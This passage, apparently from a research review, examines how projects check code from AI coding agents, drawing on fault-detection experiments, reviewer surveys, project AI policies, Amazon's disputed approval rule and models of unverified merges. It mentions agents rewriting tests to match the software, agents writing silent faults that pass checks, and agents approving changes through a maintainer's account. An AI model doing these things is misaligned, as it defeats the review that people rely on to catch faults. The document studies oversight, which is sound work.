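The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that failed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

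In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39%). Their success depended on how well they said they knew Python:

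| Python skill | People | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

How often people used AI agents was not associated with how many faults they fixed. This is the best available evidence that knowing the tool and being able to check its work are different skills.

The numbers are small, however. The beginners fixed about 2 faults out of 12 and the advanced programmers about 8 out of 14, so a couple of different outcomes would have changed the comparison. With 36 people, a correlation has to be about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The correlation for Python skill was 0.34, just above that, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of tool experience in either direction.

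The type of fault mattered at least as much as the person. Participants fixed the refund fault 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed the fault that treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. A project could therefore have its most skilled reviewer check every change and still miss most faults of certain kinds.

If these rates applied to open source, core or peripheral status would only weakly predict how well a contributor finds faults. If a project's core were half advanced and half intermediate programmers, and its periphery an equal mix of all three levels, the core would catch about 48% of silent faults and the periphery about 38%. Core contributors' knowledge of the project could widen that gap considerably, but the experiment couldn't measure this advantage because every participant was new to the code.

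#### Checking the wrong thing

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks of the agent's work, for example by rereading the requirements or running the program. They examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. In five of the 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

Repository studies count comments, later commits and CI runs, so someone who reruns the supplied example five times looks more diligent than someone who tries one refund. Experienced and inexperienced people may not differ much in how much they check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of a recent task and found that programming experience made little difference to the checking methods they reported. More than half ran the code, while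 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by someone else. If experienced people do catch more faults, it may be mostly because they know better what to test.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants in the planted-fault experiment missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A project that asks contributors whether they are confident in a change will learn little from the answer. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only relative to their own usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent fault and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. O'Brien and colleagues also found that scientists' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they had used. It was more closely related to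 their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

The missed faults also show a weakness in Anthropic's measure of success. The automatic checks passed in each case and the user was usually satisfied, so in real use many such sessions would probably have counted as verified successes.

#### Vigilance after a failure

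A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent fault came right after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Participants seem to have become complacent again after a single success, but the second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

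Feedback may have a longer effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this. One participant also said the results suggested the questions might contain a trap, a suspicion that is more reasonable in an experiment than in ordinary work. Maintainers seldom get a list of the faults they missed in recent merges.

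### Judging the agent's tests

An agent's own tests also need checking. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. For a function that returns the items two lists have in common, a correct assertion might require that every returned item appears in both lists. One incorrect assertion looked similar but failed when the first list contained the same item twice.

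Participants approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. They were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made participants more confident than no explanation did.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer bad ones, but those that remain may be no easier to spot. The result also makes the Fluent UI example more worrying. The contributor there accepted tests that Copilot had rewritten to match the software, and judging whether such tests are right seems to be hard even for people who spend 45 minutes on that task alone.

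### Faults outside the laboratory

Evidence from real work is less controlled but points in a similar direction. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding-agent sessions, including "vibe coding", where the agent writes almost everything. An automatic scanner flagged security vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits at about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone, and about 3.2 times the rate for commits where people and agents shared the work. Shared work was therefore flagged at only about 1.2 times the rate for human work. Human involvement may have prevented many of the faults, but people may also hand over whole tasks when they don't know how to do them or when security doesn't matter much.

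People's own accounts suggest that reading AI-written code helps them catch bugs. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of about 116 people, a quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. More careful readers reported accepting code with hidden bugs less often (correlation −0.53). The true relationship could be stronger, since careful readers are presumably also more likely to discover bugs they accepted earlier, or weaker, if people who think of themselves as careful underreport their mistakes.

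### Same code, different author

The older research on code review lacked an experiment in which reviewers saw identical faulty code under an insider's or an outsider's name. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. They showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, and randomly varied the labels, which described the author as a junior or very senior engineer who had or hadn't used AI.

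The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. However, reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. Reviewers of all ranks did this to a similar degree. The effect of seniority was fairly small, at about 0.15 points on a standardised scale for the code as a whole. Butler and colleagues estimate, in what they call an order-of-magnitude comparison, that this bias might explain roughly a third of the difference in pushback between junior and senior engineers in an earlier study of Google's code reviews.

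Job level at Microsoft differs from standing in an open-source project, which people earn in front of the colleagues who review their work. But if a job title alone can raise the ratings of faulty code, a familiar maintainer's name may well do the same, including for code that the maintainer's agent wrote.

A more prominent AI label may attract attention without changing the outcome. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements did not suggest that they reviewed it more thoroughly. The label was a highlighted block that included an invented prompt, so they may have spent some of the extra time looking at the label itself or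 comparing the code with the prompt.

Both experiments used code with planted bugs, but neither measured how many the reviewers found. Microsoft's reviewers left about as many comments for senior authors as for junior ones, which could mean they searched equally hard or commented on different things. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one. Butler and colleagues could still count how many bugs reviewers found under each label, since they have the comments and know where the bugs are.

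## What reviewers say and what projects and companies require

Reviewers say they ask for more explanation when AI wrote a change, and most would take special steps with a newcomer they suspected of submitting AI-written code and then leaving. But few projects have written rules that treat newcomers and regular contributors differently. Amazon disputes a well-known report of such a rule at the company.

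For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents said how likely they would be to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if CI had passed, answering once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones.

| Kind of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
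|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring, which had by far the largest drop, means reorganising code without changing what it does. A project's tests rarely cover everything that has to stay the same, so a reviewer who accepts a colleague's refactoring without questions is partly trusting the colleague. Reviewers seem much less willing to accept refactoring on trust when an AI wrote the code.

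Even so, willingness to accept a change depended more on the kind of change than on who wrote it. For human-written changes, it ranged from 86.2% for cleanup to 8.4% for login and security, a far wider gap than any between human-written and AI-written changes of the same kind.

The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these figures suggest. All respondents answered the human version first, and the AI version put more emphasis on the need for a person to explain the change. Someone who has just rated a human-written change may assume that the next question calls for a different answer. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the differences as upper limits. Question order can't easily explain why ratings fell so much more for refactoring than for cleanup, but it could have lowered all the AI ratings somewhat. Giving half the respondents the AI version first would have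 shown the size of this effect.

In the earlier experiment with Microsoft engineers, an AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code. The two results don't contradict each other, because rating code is different from deciding whether to ask for an explanation. But the experiment is another reason for caution, since reviewers may treat AI-written code less differently in practice than they say they would.

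### Experience and stated caution

Experienced reviewers lowered their ratings for AI-written changes about as much as inexperienced ones did. The correlation between years of code review and the size of the drop was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.17), so any link is likely to be weak. Respondents' experience varied enough for a strong link to show up, since about a third had reviewed code for at most three years and nearly half for more than seven.

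This is some evidence against the idea that veterans are generally more wary or more trusting of agents. It is weaker evidence about core and peripheral contributors, because Rahman and colleagues didn't compare people by their standing in a project. Someone can review code at a company for 16 years and be a newcomer to every open-source project they send a fix to.

Of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about changes in how they review, 62.5% described checking AI-written code more actively, for example by running it themselves or looking for unusual cases that the tests missed. One had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" because agents write so many tests that look sound but prove little.

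These answers and the repository records can both be accurate, even though most agentic pull requests in the records have no recorded human review. The survey asked about reviewing submissions, while most agentic pull requests in the public data were merged by the people who used the agents. A maintainer might closely examine every AI-written change from a stranger and still merge their own agent's work after a quick look. The survey results don't show how often that happens.

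The people who answered may also be unusually interested in the subject. The researchers collected about 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn. They received 261 responses, so at most about 7% of the people on the email list replied.

### Newcomers suspected of using AI

Rahman and colleagues also asked how people would handle a suspected "drive-by" pull request, one that a newcomer had made with AI and might not stay to maintain. Of the 239 respondents, 193 (80.8%) chose at least one kind of special handling, including:

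- asking the newcomer to show that they understood the change before review (55.6%)
- requiring them to discuss the issue before submitting code (38.1%)
- holding them to a stricter standard than established contributors (33.1%)
- running automatic screening before a person looked at the change (29.7%)
- moving the change down the queue (23.8%)
- closing changes that looked like unedited AI output (12.6%)

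The question behind the 80.8% figure combined being new, using AI and appearing to have no lasting interest in the project, so the figure doesn't show that those reviewers would be stricter with newcomers in general. The survey had no matching question about a newcomer's careless handwritten change or a core contributor's careless AI-written one. Only a third of respondents chose the third option, which comes closest to measuring an effect of status because it explicitly compares newcomers with established contributors.

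About 82% of respondents considered a newcomer's professional response to feedback highly influential, and 81% said the same about good evidence of testing. Only 23% said the same about an active GitHub profile.

Reviewers may still consider reputation, because a busy profile is mostly evidence of work elsewhere, while a core contributor's reputation comes from years of work that colleagues in the project have seen. When Rahman and colleagues asked what made people feel obliged to treat a submitter carefully or fairly, 24 of the 129 usable answers mentioned an existing relationship or service to the community, and 76 mentioned visible effort, being new or wanting to learn. Newcomers can therefore get more patience or more suspicion, depending on whether they seem to be trying.

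### Rules in 209 projects

Most projects have no written rule about AI. Hora and Robbes found one in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, combined those policies with 106 from a volunteer-compiled list. After removing duplicates, they had policies from 209 projects. They first classified the policies with Claude Code, then checked every case by hand.

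Of these projects, 42 banned AI-written contributions and 34 allowed them under stated conditions. The most common reason for a ban was the burden on maintainers, which 34 of the 42 mentioned. All the projects that set conditions required contributors to understand what they submitted.

Only 17 of the 209 projects (8%) distinguished new contributors from regular ones. Robles and German describe several ways they did so, and some projects used more than one:

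- Six, including the JavaScript checker ESLint, limited contributions to work that maintainers had accepted or discussed beforehand.
- Six, including LLVM and Firefox, protected easy issues meant for beginners.
- Five, including Ghostty and Polars, exempted trusted maintainers from their AI rules.
- Four, including the Linux kernel and curl, relied on unwritten trust.
- Three, including CPython, had stricter rules for people in mentorship programmes.

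The 8% figure isn't an estimate for open source as a whole, because Robles and German set out to collect a wide range of policies, and the volunteers' list included many more bans than the sample of popular repositories did. The figure also depends on what counts as a distinction, since protecting beginners' issues is quite different from giving maintainers more freedom.

An AI policy that applies to everyone may still affect outsiders more than core contributors. Projects usually enforce these policies by rejecting pull requests or banning people, which depends on someone looking at the change. If a policy requires contributors to understand their code, a reviewer can question an outsider about it, but a core contributor who merges their own agent's work may never be questioned. Counting the policies that mention contributor status therefore probably understates how differently projects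 treat the two groups.

Some projects are stricter about AI-written bug reports than about AI-written code. NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib, for example, allow AI-written code if contributors disclose it but ban AI-written descriptions of issues. Robles and German explain that tests can help tell correct code from incorrect, while an invented bug looks the same as a real one until someone spends time trying to reproduce it.

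### Four different approaches

The rules vary widely across projects such as Ghostty (a terminal, which is a program for typing commands), Zig (a programming language), LLVM (a toolkit for building compilers) and the Linux kernel (the central part of the Linux operating system).

| Project | AI-written code from outsiders | AI-written code from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty | Only for issues the project has accepted | At their own discretion |
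| Zig | Banned | Banned |
| LLVM | Allowed if they have read and reviewed it, but not for beginners' issues | The same |
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews it and takes responsibility | The same |

#### Ghostty

In January 2026, Ghostty limited AI-written contributions from non-maintainers to accepted issues and said it would immediately close their drive-by pull requests with AI-generated content. Ghostty's *AI Policy* exempts maintainers because they have "proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment".

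This is probably the clearest written example of the old privilege of core contributors carrying over to agents. The exemption covers only the rules on using AI, though, so it doesn't show that maintainers merge each other's changes without review.

The rule is reasonable if people who write good code also supervise agents well. The experiment with planted faults partly supports this, because advanced programmers did better than beginners but still missed many faults. A good record is a reason to expect better checking, but a second reviewer is still needed.

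#### Zig

Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, compares accepting new contributors to playing poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". Cro, the Zig Software Foundation's vice-president of community, writes that maintainers could often make a change themselves faster than they could help a newcomer finish it. They help anyway because some newcomers become trusted contributors who later do a great deal of work.

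Suppose it takes a maintainer five hours to help a newcomer with a change and three hours to write it alone, so helping takes two hours longer. If one newcomer in ten stays and eventually saves the maintainers 100 hours, the project gains an average of eight hours for each newcomer it helps. If only one in a hundred stays, the project loses an average of one hour for each.

Cro argues that contributors who rely on AI are a greater risk, and that Zig has plenty of others to choose from. The project had received AI-written changes that didn't compile and first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Other changes looked fine until discussion showed that their authors were passing on a model's mistaken answers. Cro accepts that someone who uses AI could be a good contributor, but considers it irrational for Zig to take the risk.

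The argument is persuasive for a project with more willing newcomers than it can teach. It depends on AI users being less likely to become good long-term contributors, a claim Cro supports with the project's experience rather than figures. It is also a better reason to restrict AI use by newcomers than to ban it for everyone, because the project already knows whether its core contributors are worth the investment.

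A ban can also keep out useful work, though it may have made no difference in the case Willison (2026) describes. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, modified their own copy of Zig so that Bun compiled four times as fast. They said the ban was why they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig, but a Zig core contributor said the project wouldn't have accepted it anyway.

#### LLVM

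LLVM requires people to read and review everything an AI has written for them before they ask anyone else to look at it, and to be able to answer questions about it. It also bans automatic reviewers that post comments nobody has checked and agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

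LLVM also forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue". *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added this rule because these issues are meant to help newcomers get to know the code. An agent could presumably fix many of them easily, but newcomers wouldn't learn from that.

Robles and German count LLVM among the projects that distinguish new contributors from regular ones. But LLVM's ban on using AI for these issues applies "whether you are a newcomer or not", so it depends on the task, not the contributor. The ban is also meant to help people learn, so it is poor evidence that LLVM distrusts newcomers' ability to check an agent's code.

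Newcomers get separate advice to start with small changes they can fully understand. An earlier LLVM draft suggested a limit of 150 added lines, excluding tests, but the person who proposed it called the number "completely arbitrary". The later policy gives no number. That seems sensible, because a 20-line change can be harder to check than a 200-line one, although a fixed limit would be easier to enforce.

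#### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document requires the person who submits AI-written code to review all of it, take full responsibility for it, and add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to contribute it. An agent can't add this line because only a person can make that legal commitment.

The kernel also has detailed instructions for agents that find and fix bugs. The agent should try to demonstrate any bug that isn't trivial, build the fix and verify that it works. It has to state explicitly anything it couldn't test. The agent must never send anything itself, so a person has to decide whether to submit the result.

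These requirements are the same for first-time and veteran contributors. But Robles and German found that maintainers in four projects, including the Linux kernel, rely on unwritten trust, and the kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lists maintaining trust between submitters and reviewers among its aims. A maintainer may therefore question a stranger's claim to have reviewed everything and accept the same claim from a colleague, without anyone breaking a rule.

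### How vouching works

Some projects decide who may submit code before anyone reads it. Vouch, a free tool by Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, keeps a list of approved people in a simple text file. Each project chooses which activities require approval.

Suppose Ben's hypothetical project required Vouch for pull requests. If a stranger opened one, an automatic job could check whether anyone had vouched for them and close the pull request if nobody had. Ben could let them submit code by vouching for them in a comment on an issue. He could also block someone who repeatedly sent bad changes by "denouncing" them. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists, so a person trusted by one project doesn't have to start again at another.

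Vouching could deter people who send dozens of changes they haven't read, hoping one gets merged. Blocking them does little if they can open another account, but a new account would also need someone to vouch for it. Maintainers would also have fewer pull requests to read and might have more time to check the rest.

However, a maintainer who vouches for someone is only saying that the person seems worth dealing with, perhaps after a short conversation. That doesn't verify the code in the person's next change, so a pull request from an approved contributor needs as much review as before. If reviewers start to treat approval as a sign of quality, they could end up checking less.

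Sharing lists also spreads mistakes. If 20 projects accept each other's approvals automatically, someone who wants access to all of them only has to convince the least careful one. Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor after more than two years of useful work, would have had little trouble getting approval. An unfair denunciation could spread the same way and shut a newcomer out of projects they had never contacted.

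The effect on honest newcomers depends on how people get approval. Ghostty uses vouching for first-time contributors and expects everyone to be able to explain their changes without AI. A short conversation about a planned fix is a modest requirement, and it may reveal more about someone's understanding than a polished patch. If approval mostly went to people the maintainers already knew, it would add to the advantages that core contributors and their acquaintances have.

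### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, much as core contributors review outsiders' pull requests. The newspaper had obtained internal messages from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, about a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder summarises the report in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

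Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell announced or proposed a requirement that Amazon never put into effect. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened, so the episode is weak evidence that large companies use seniority to decide who checks AI-written code.

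Other reports describe a rule based on which system a change affects. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that this was a temporary measure for about 335 systems, including ordering and payments. Amazon's denial doesn't contradict these reports, because it concerned approval rules for engineers who use AI.

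Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the outages. The newspaper reported that a document prepared for a meeting about them originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error have such a wide effect.

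If Amazon's account is right, a rule requiring approval for AI-written code wouldn't have covered this incident, because a person wrote whatever code was involved. Repository studies that search for an agent's name on commits would miss it too. People can rely too much on an AI's explanation of a system and then make a mistake themselves.

### Whether people follow the rules

A written rule is only indirect evidence of what people do. Maintainers closed many of the slop pull requests described earlier for breaking a project's AI policy, and Cro describes people who claimed not to have used AI but then plainly relied on it during the review.

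Policies may still change behaviour. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer review discussions. The policies could have caused this, but projects with active and attentive maintainers may also be more likely to write a policy.

Reviewers' stated preferences can also differ from what their projects do. Only 12.6% of the survey's respondents said they would close a suspected newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. Yet Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 281 project policies in which closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure. Respondents may have wanted to appear welcoming, or they may find it easier to be patient with one hypothetical newcomer than with many real ones.

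The requirement to read AI-written code is especially hard to enforce because reading leaves no trace. A contributor can claim to have read everything, and a reviewer can only ask questions and judge the answers. Even contributors who did read the code can miss faults and still be confident in it. The kernel's sign-off records who is responsible for any faults, but doesn't show whether that person looked for them.

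Reviewers can more easily check that a contributor has met a requirement when meeting it produces evidence. The kernel's instruction to demonstrate a bug gives reviewers something to run, whoever found the bug. LLVM's examples of good contributions include a pull request with an Alive2 proof, which is as useful from a stranger as from a core contributor. Alive2 is a tool that checks mathematically whether an optimisation preserves what a program does.

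Many of the survey's respondents wanted more rules of this kind. Rahman and colleagues asked what one guideline people would change in their teams. In 57 of the 171 usable answers, respondents asked for evidence suited to the type of change. One person wanted AI-written database changes to come with a note on how to undo them. In another 26 answers, respondents wanted riskier changes to go to someone responsible for the relevant area, such as a security specialist.

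Of the 209 policies that Robles and German studied, only that of DuckDB, a database system, explicitly separated bug fixes from new features. The project reasoned that people can verify whether a bug is gone, but need design judgement to decide whether a feature is right.

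## Should oversight follow status, role, or the change itself?

A project that can't closely read every agentic change has to decide which ones get extra attention. It could base that decision on the contributor's status, people's roles in the change, how well the contributor understands the task, the risk of the change, the repository's own rules, or the agent that wrote the code. The evidence favours automatic checks on every merge and a second person's approval for risky changes, whoever submits them. Status is more useful for deciding who may give that approval than for deciding which changes need it.

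| Basis for extra checks | Does it predict missing verification? | Is it easy to game? | Cost to reviewers | Fair to newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor status | Weakly | Yes, by building a record with an agent | High where most contributors are peripheral | No |
| Role in the change | Yes for outside review, poorly for CI | Yes, if agents use people's accounts | High if every self-merge needs a second person | Yes, if it binds maintainers too |
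| Task expertise | Probably, for faults that tests miss | Easy to claim, harder to demonstrate | High, since someone has to assess it | Mostly |
| Risk of the change | Better at predicting harm than missing checks | Sometimes, by splitting or disguising changes | Low if few changes are risky | Yes |
| Repository's rules | Probably best | Only by people or agents who can change the settings | Low | Yes |
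| Agent | Yes, for visible review | Yes, by leaving out the label | Moderate | Partly |

These are rough judgements, because nobody has compared all six on the same projects.

### Finding the merges without checks

In the direct comparison by Cynthia and colleagues, 19.1% of peripheral developers' 5,319 self-merges had no CI checks, compared with 11.2% of core developers' 1,018. That is about 1,016 and 114 merges, or 1,130 in total. Several rules could have caught them:

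| Rule | Merges affected | Unchecked merges caught |
|---|---|---|
| Look harder at all peripheral developers' merges | 5,319 (84%) | 1,016 (90%) |
| Look harder at the same number of merges, picked at random | 5,319 (84%) | about 950 (84%) |
| Stop any merge without checks | 1,130 (18%) | 1,130 (100%) |

Reviewing every merge by a peripheral developer would catch 90% of the unchecked merges, but peripheral developers made 84% of all merges. A reviewer would therefore look at 5.2 merges for each unchecked one, compared with 5.6 when picking at random. Even if peripheral developers had skipped checks five times as often as core developers, the reviewer would still have to look at 84% of merges.

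The comparison gives the last rule a slight advantage, because GitHub records whether a check ran and the rule doesn't need to predict it. That advantage is also the best argument for the rule, since a project has little reason to use someone's status to guess at something it can observe directly.

CI is only one form of verification, though, and people may have tested some of those 1,130 merges by hand. Under the rule, a repository without CI would have to set it up before anyone could merge, and a maintainer in a hurry could satisfy the requirement with a job that always passes.

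Status may also matter more for faults that CI can't detect. By the earlier estimate from the planted-fault experiment, core developers would catch about 48% of these silent faults and peripheral developers about 38%. If each of the 6,337 self-merges had contained one such fault, peripheral developers would have missed about 3,300 and core developers about 530. Peripheral developers would account for 86% of the missed faults, again barely above their share of merges. The real difference between the groups could be larger, since core contributors also know their own project.

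### The best case for status

Checking a contributor's status takes almost no effort and is easier than judging risk or expertise. GitHub already records each account's relation to a repository, such as owner, member or past contributor, so a project can sort pull requests before anyone reads the code.

Status also reflects accountability, since core contributors usually have to repair what they break. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated review system that depends mainly on the risk of each change but also sets conditions for the author. To merge before any human review, an author must have an eligible job or have made more than 10 changes in the past year. The author must also be linked to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something breaks, and software engineering interns need 60 days of employment.

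These conditions are reasonable but easy to meet. Someone with 11 changes in the past year can meet the first one while still being far from a core contributor. The on-call condition directly addresses whether somebody will be available to deal with a fault. An open-source project could do the same by asking who will maintain a new feature, which a newcomer can answer as well as a veteran.

Basing oversight on status also saves effort only if contributors are correctly labeled as core or peripheral, and different measures of the core often pick different people. An agent can now produce a long record of commits quickly, and the xz attacker earned a trusted position through useful work.

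Newcomers are at a further disadvantage because they can improve a patch in an afternoon but need much longer to build a two-year track record. Cynthia and colleagues suggest standard checklists so that reviewers judge the agent's contribution rather than the contributor's reputation. That would help most if maintainers used the same checklists on each other's changes, which already get less review.

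*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) compared how often insiders' and outsiders' merged pull requests were reviewed in MOSAIC-3M, a dataset of agentic and human-written changes. Other people had reviewed 50.4% of the pull requests from owners, members and collaborators, and 71.4% of those from outsiders. Among 2,232 pull requests from outsiders, the rate was 82.7% for human-written ones and 63.6% for agentic ones. That gap of 19 percentage points was almost as large as the 21-point gap between insiders and outsiders.

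After adjusting for the size of the change, tests and the project's popularity, researchers found that an agentic change had 63.7% lower odds of review. This is worrying because outsiders without merge rights need someone else to merge their changes, so if the labels are right, maintainers merged more than a third of outsiders' agentic changes with no recorded review.

However, the labels may be wrong. If the study counted Copilot's and Devin's own accounts as outsiders, some of the unreviewed changes may have come from maintainers' agents. Agents may also have worked in repositories where people review fewer changes of any kind.

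### Dividing the variation

A multilevel model could separate these explanations. It estimates how much an outcome varies between groups, such as repositories, and how much it varies within them. For merge *i*, by developer *j* in repository *k*, let *p* be the probability that the merge is unverified:

log(*p*ᵢⱼₖ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼₖ)) = β₀ + β₁*S*ⱼₖ + β₂*T*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + *r*ₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. *S* is 1 if the developer is core in that repository at the time and 0 otherwise. *T* is the type of change, which needs several terms, such as one for documentation and one for login code. The last two terms are the developer's and the repository's tendencies to skip verification, after accounting for everything else. Each has an average of zero and a variance that the model estimates.

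Variance between repositories would be zero if every repository left 18% of merges unverified, but it would account for nearly all the variation if 18% of repositories verified nothing and the rest verified everything.

To get each part's share, researchers divide its variance by the total. The total includes π²/3, or about 3.29, which is the variance this kind of model assigns to whatever it can't explain. Ignoring any overlap between the parts, the repository's share is:

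*V*(repository) / [*V*(status) + *V*(type) + *V*(developer) + *V*(repository) + 3.29]

The shares would point to different policies:

| Where most of the variation lies | Policy it would support |
|---|---|
| Status | Different rules for core and peripheral contributors |
| Type of change | Rules attached to certain files or kinds of work |
| Individual developers | Feedback or limits for people who often skip checks, whatever their status |
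| Repositories | Better settings, such as required CI |
| None of these | Automatic checks on every merge, plus random inspections |

The CI figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in merging without checks status accounts for. Peripheral developers' odds of merging without checks were 1.87 times core developers' odds, and the natural logarithm of 1.87 is 0.63. Core developers made 16% of the merges, so the variance of the status term is 0.63² × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.05. In a model with no other terms, status accounts for about 1.6% of the variation.

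No published study seems to have fitted the whole model to unverified merges. The data from Cynthia and colleagues couldn't support it, because they removed developers who had worked with agents in more than one repository, and most of the remaining repositories had only one developer in the sample. When a developer and a repository appear only together in the data, a model can't separate the effect of a careless developer from the effect of poor repository settings.

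Russo comes closest, with a model that includes a term for the repository but none for the developer. After adjusting for the change, the agent and the repository's observable features, the repository accounted for 78% of the remaining variance in whether an agentic pull request got any review or comment. This implies that the odds of a response are about 30 times higher in a repository one standard deviation more inclined to respond, a much larger effect than the ratio of 1.87 for status.

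The two figures measure different things, though. Russo's outcome includes comments by bots and by the pull request's author, and if one person does all of a repository's agentic work, that person's habits count as the repository's. The repository's share was also lower for other outcomes, such as 0.26 for rejection. Zhang and colleagues used a similar model for human-written pull requests, but they modeled acceptance, and their percentages are shares of the explained variation only.

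Still, Russo's results suggest that settings and habits shared across a repository matter a great deal. Few projects have a written policy on agents' contributions. Of the 316 repositories where he could date the relevant files, 169 had a file of instructions for agents, but only seven had a contribution policy in force when an agent opened a pull request.

A factor can be important even if it explains only a small share of the variation. If 4.5% of changes touched sensitive files and had five times the usual odds of going unverified, that would account for only about 3% of the variation, because such changes are rare. But a rule for them would take little effort and could prevent the worst faults.

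### Separating the person who instructs from the person who approves

In its blog article *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub holds the developer who clicks "Merge" accountable for the code. This rule is clear, but it doesn't provide a second opinion when the same developer instructed the agent.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* recommends that projects consider requiring approval from a third party. In its model, having the same person submit and close a pull request multiplied the odds of merging by about 219 for human-written changes and 5,419 for agentic ones. These ratios mostly show that people seldom reject their own work, not that the merged code was bad.

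Requiring a second person every time would take a lot of work. In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, the requirement would have applied to 6,337 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (93%). Many small projects also have nobody to ask.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of the London startup Bashi AI, shows that the separation can also be purely formal. Manji leads the startup's three-person engineering team as technical lead and runs many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, the main branch accepted only changes that had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic dependency updates, all 263 merges in the following two weeks met both conditions.

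In 71 of the changes (27%), however, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the engineer's change also carried a sign that an agent had helped write it. GitHub's records showed one person approving another's work. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents, but kept no record of which, so the figures don't mean that all 71 changes lacked human judgement.

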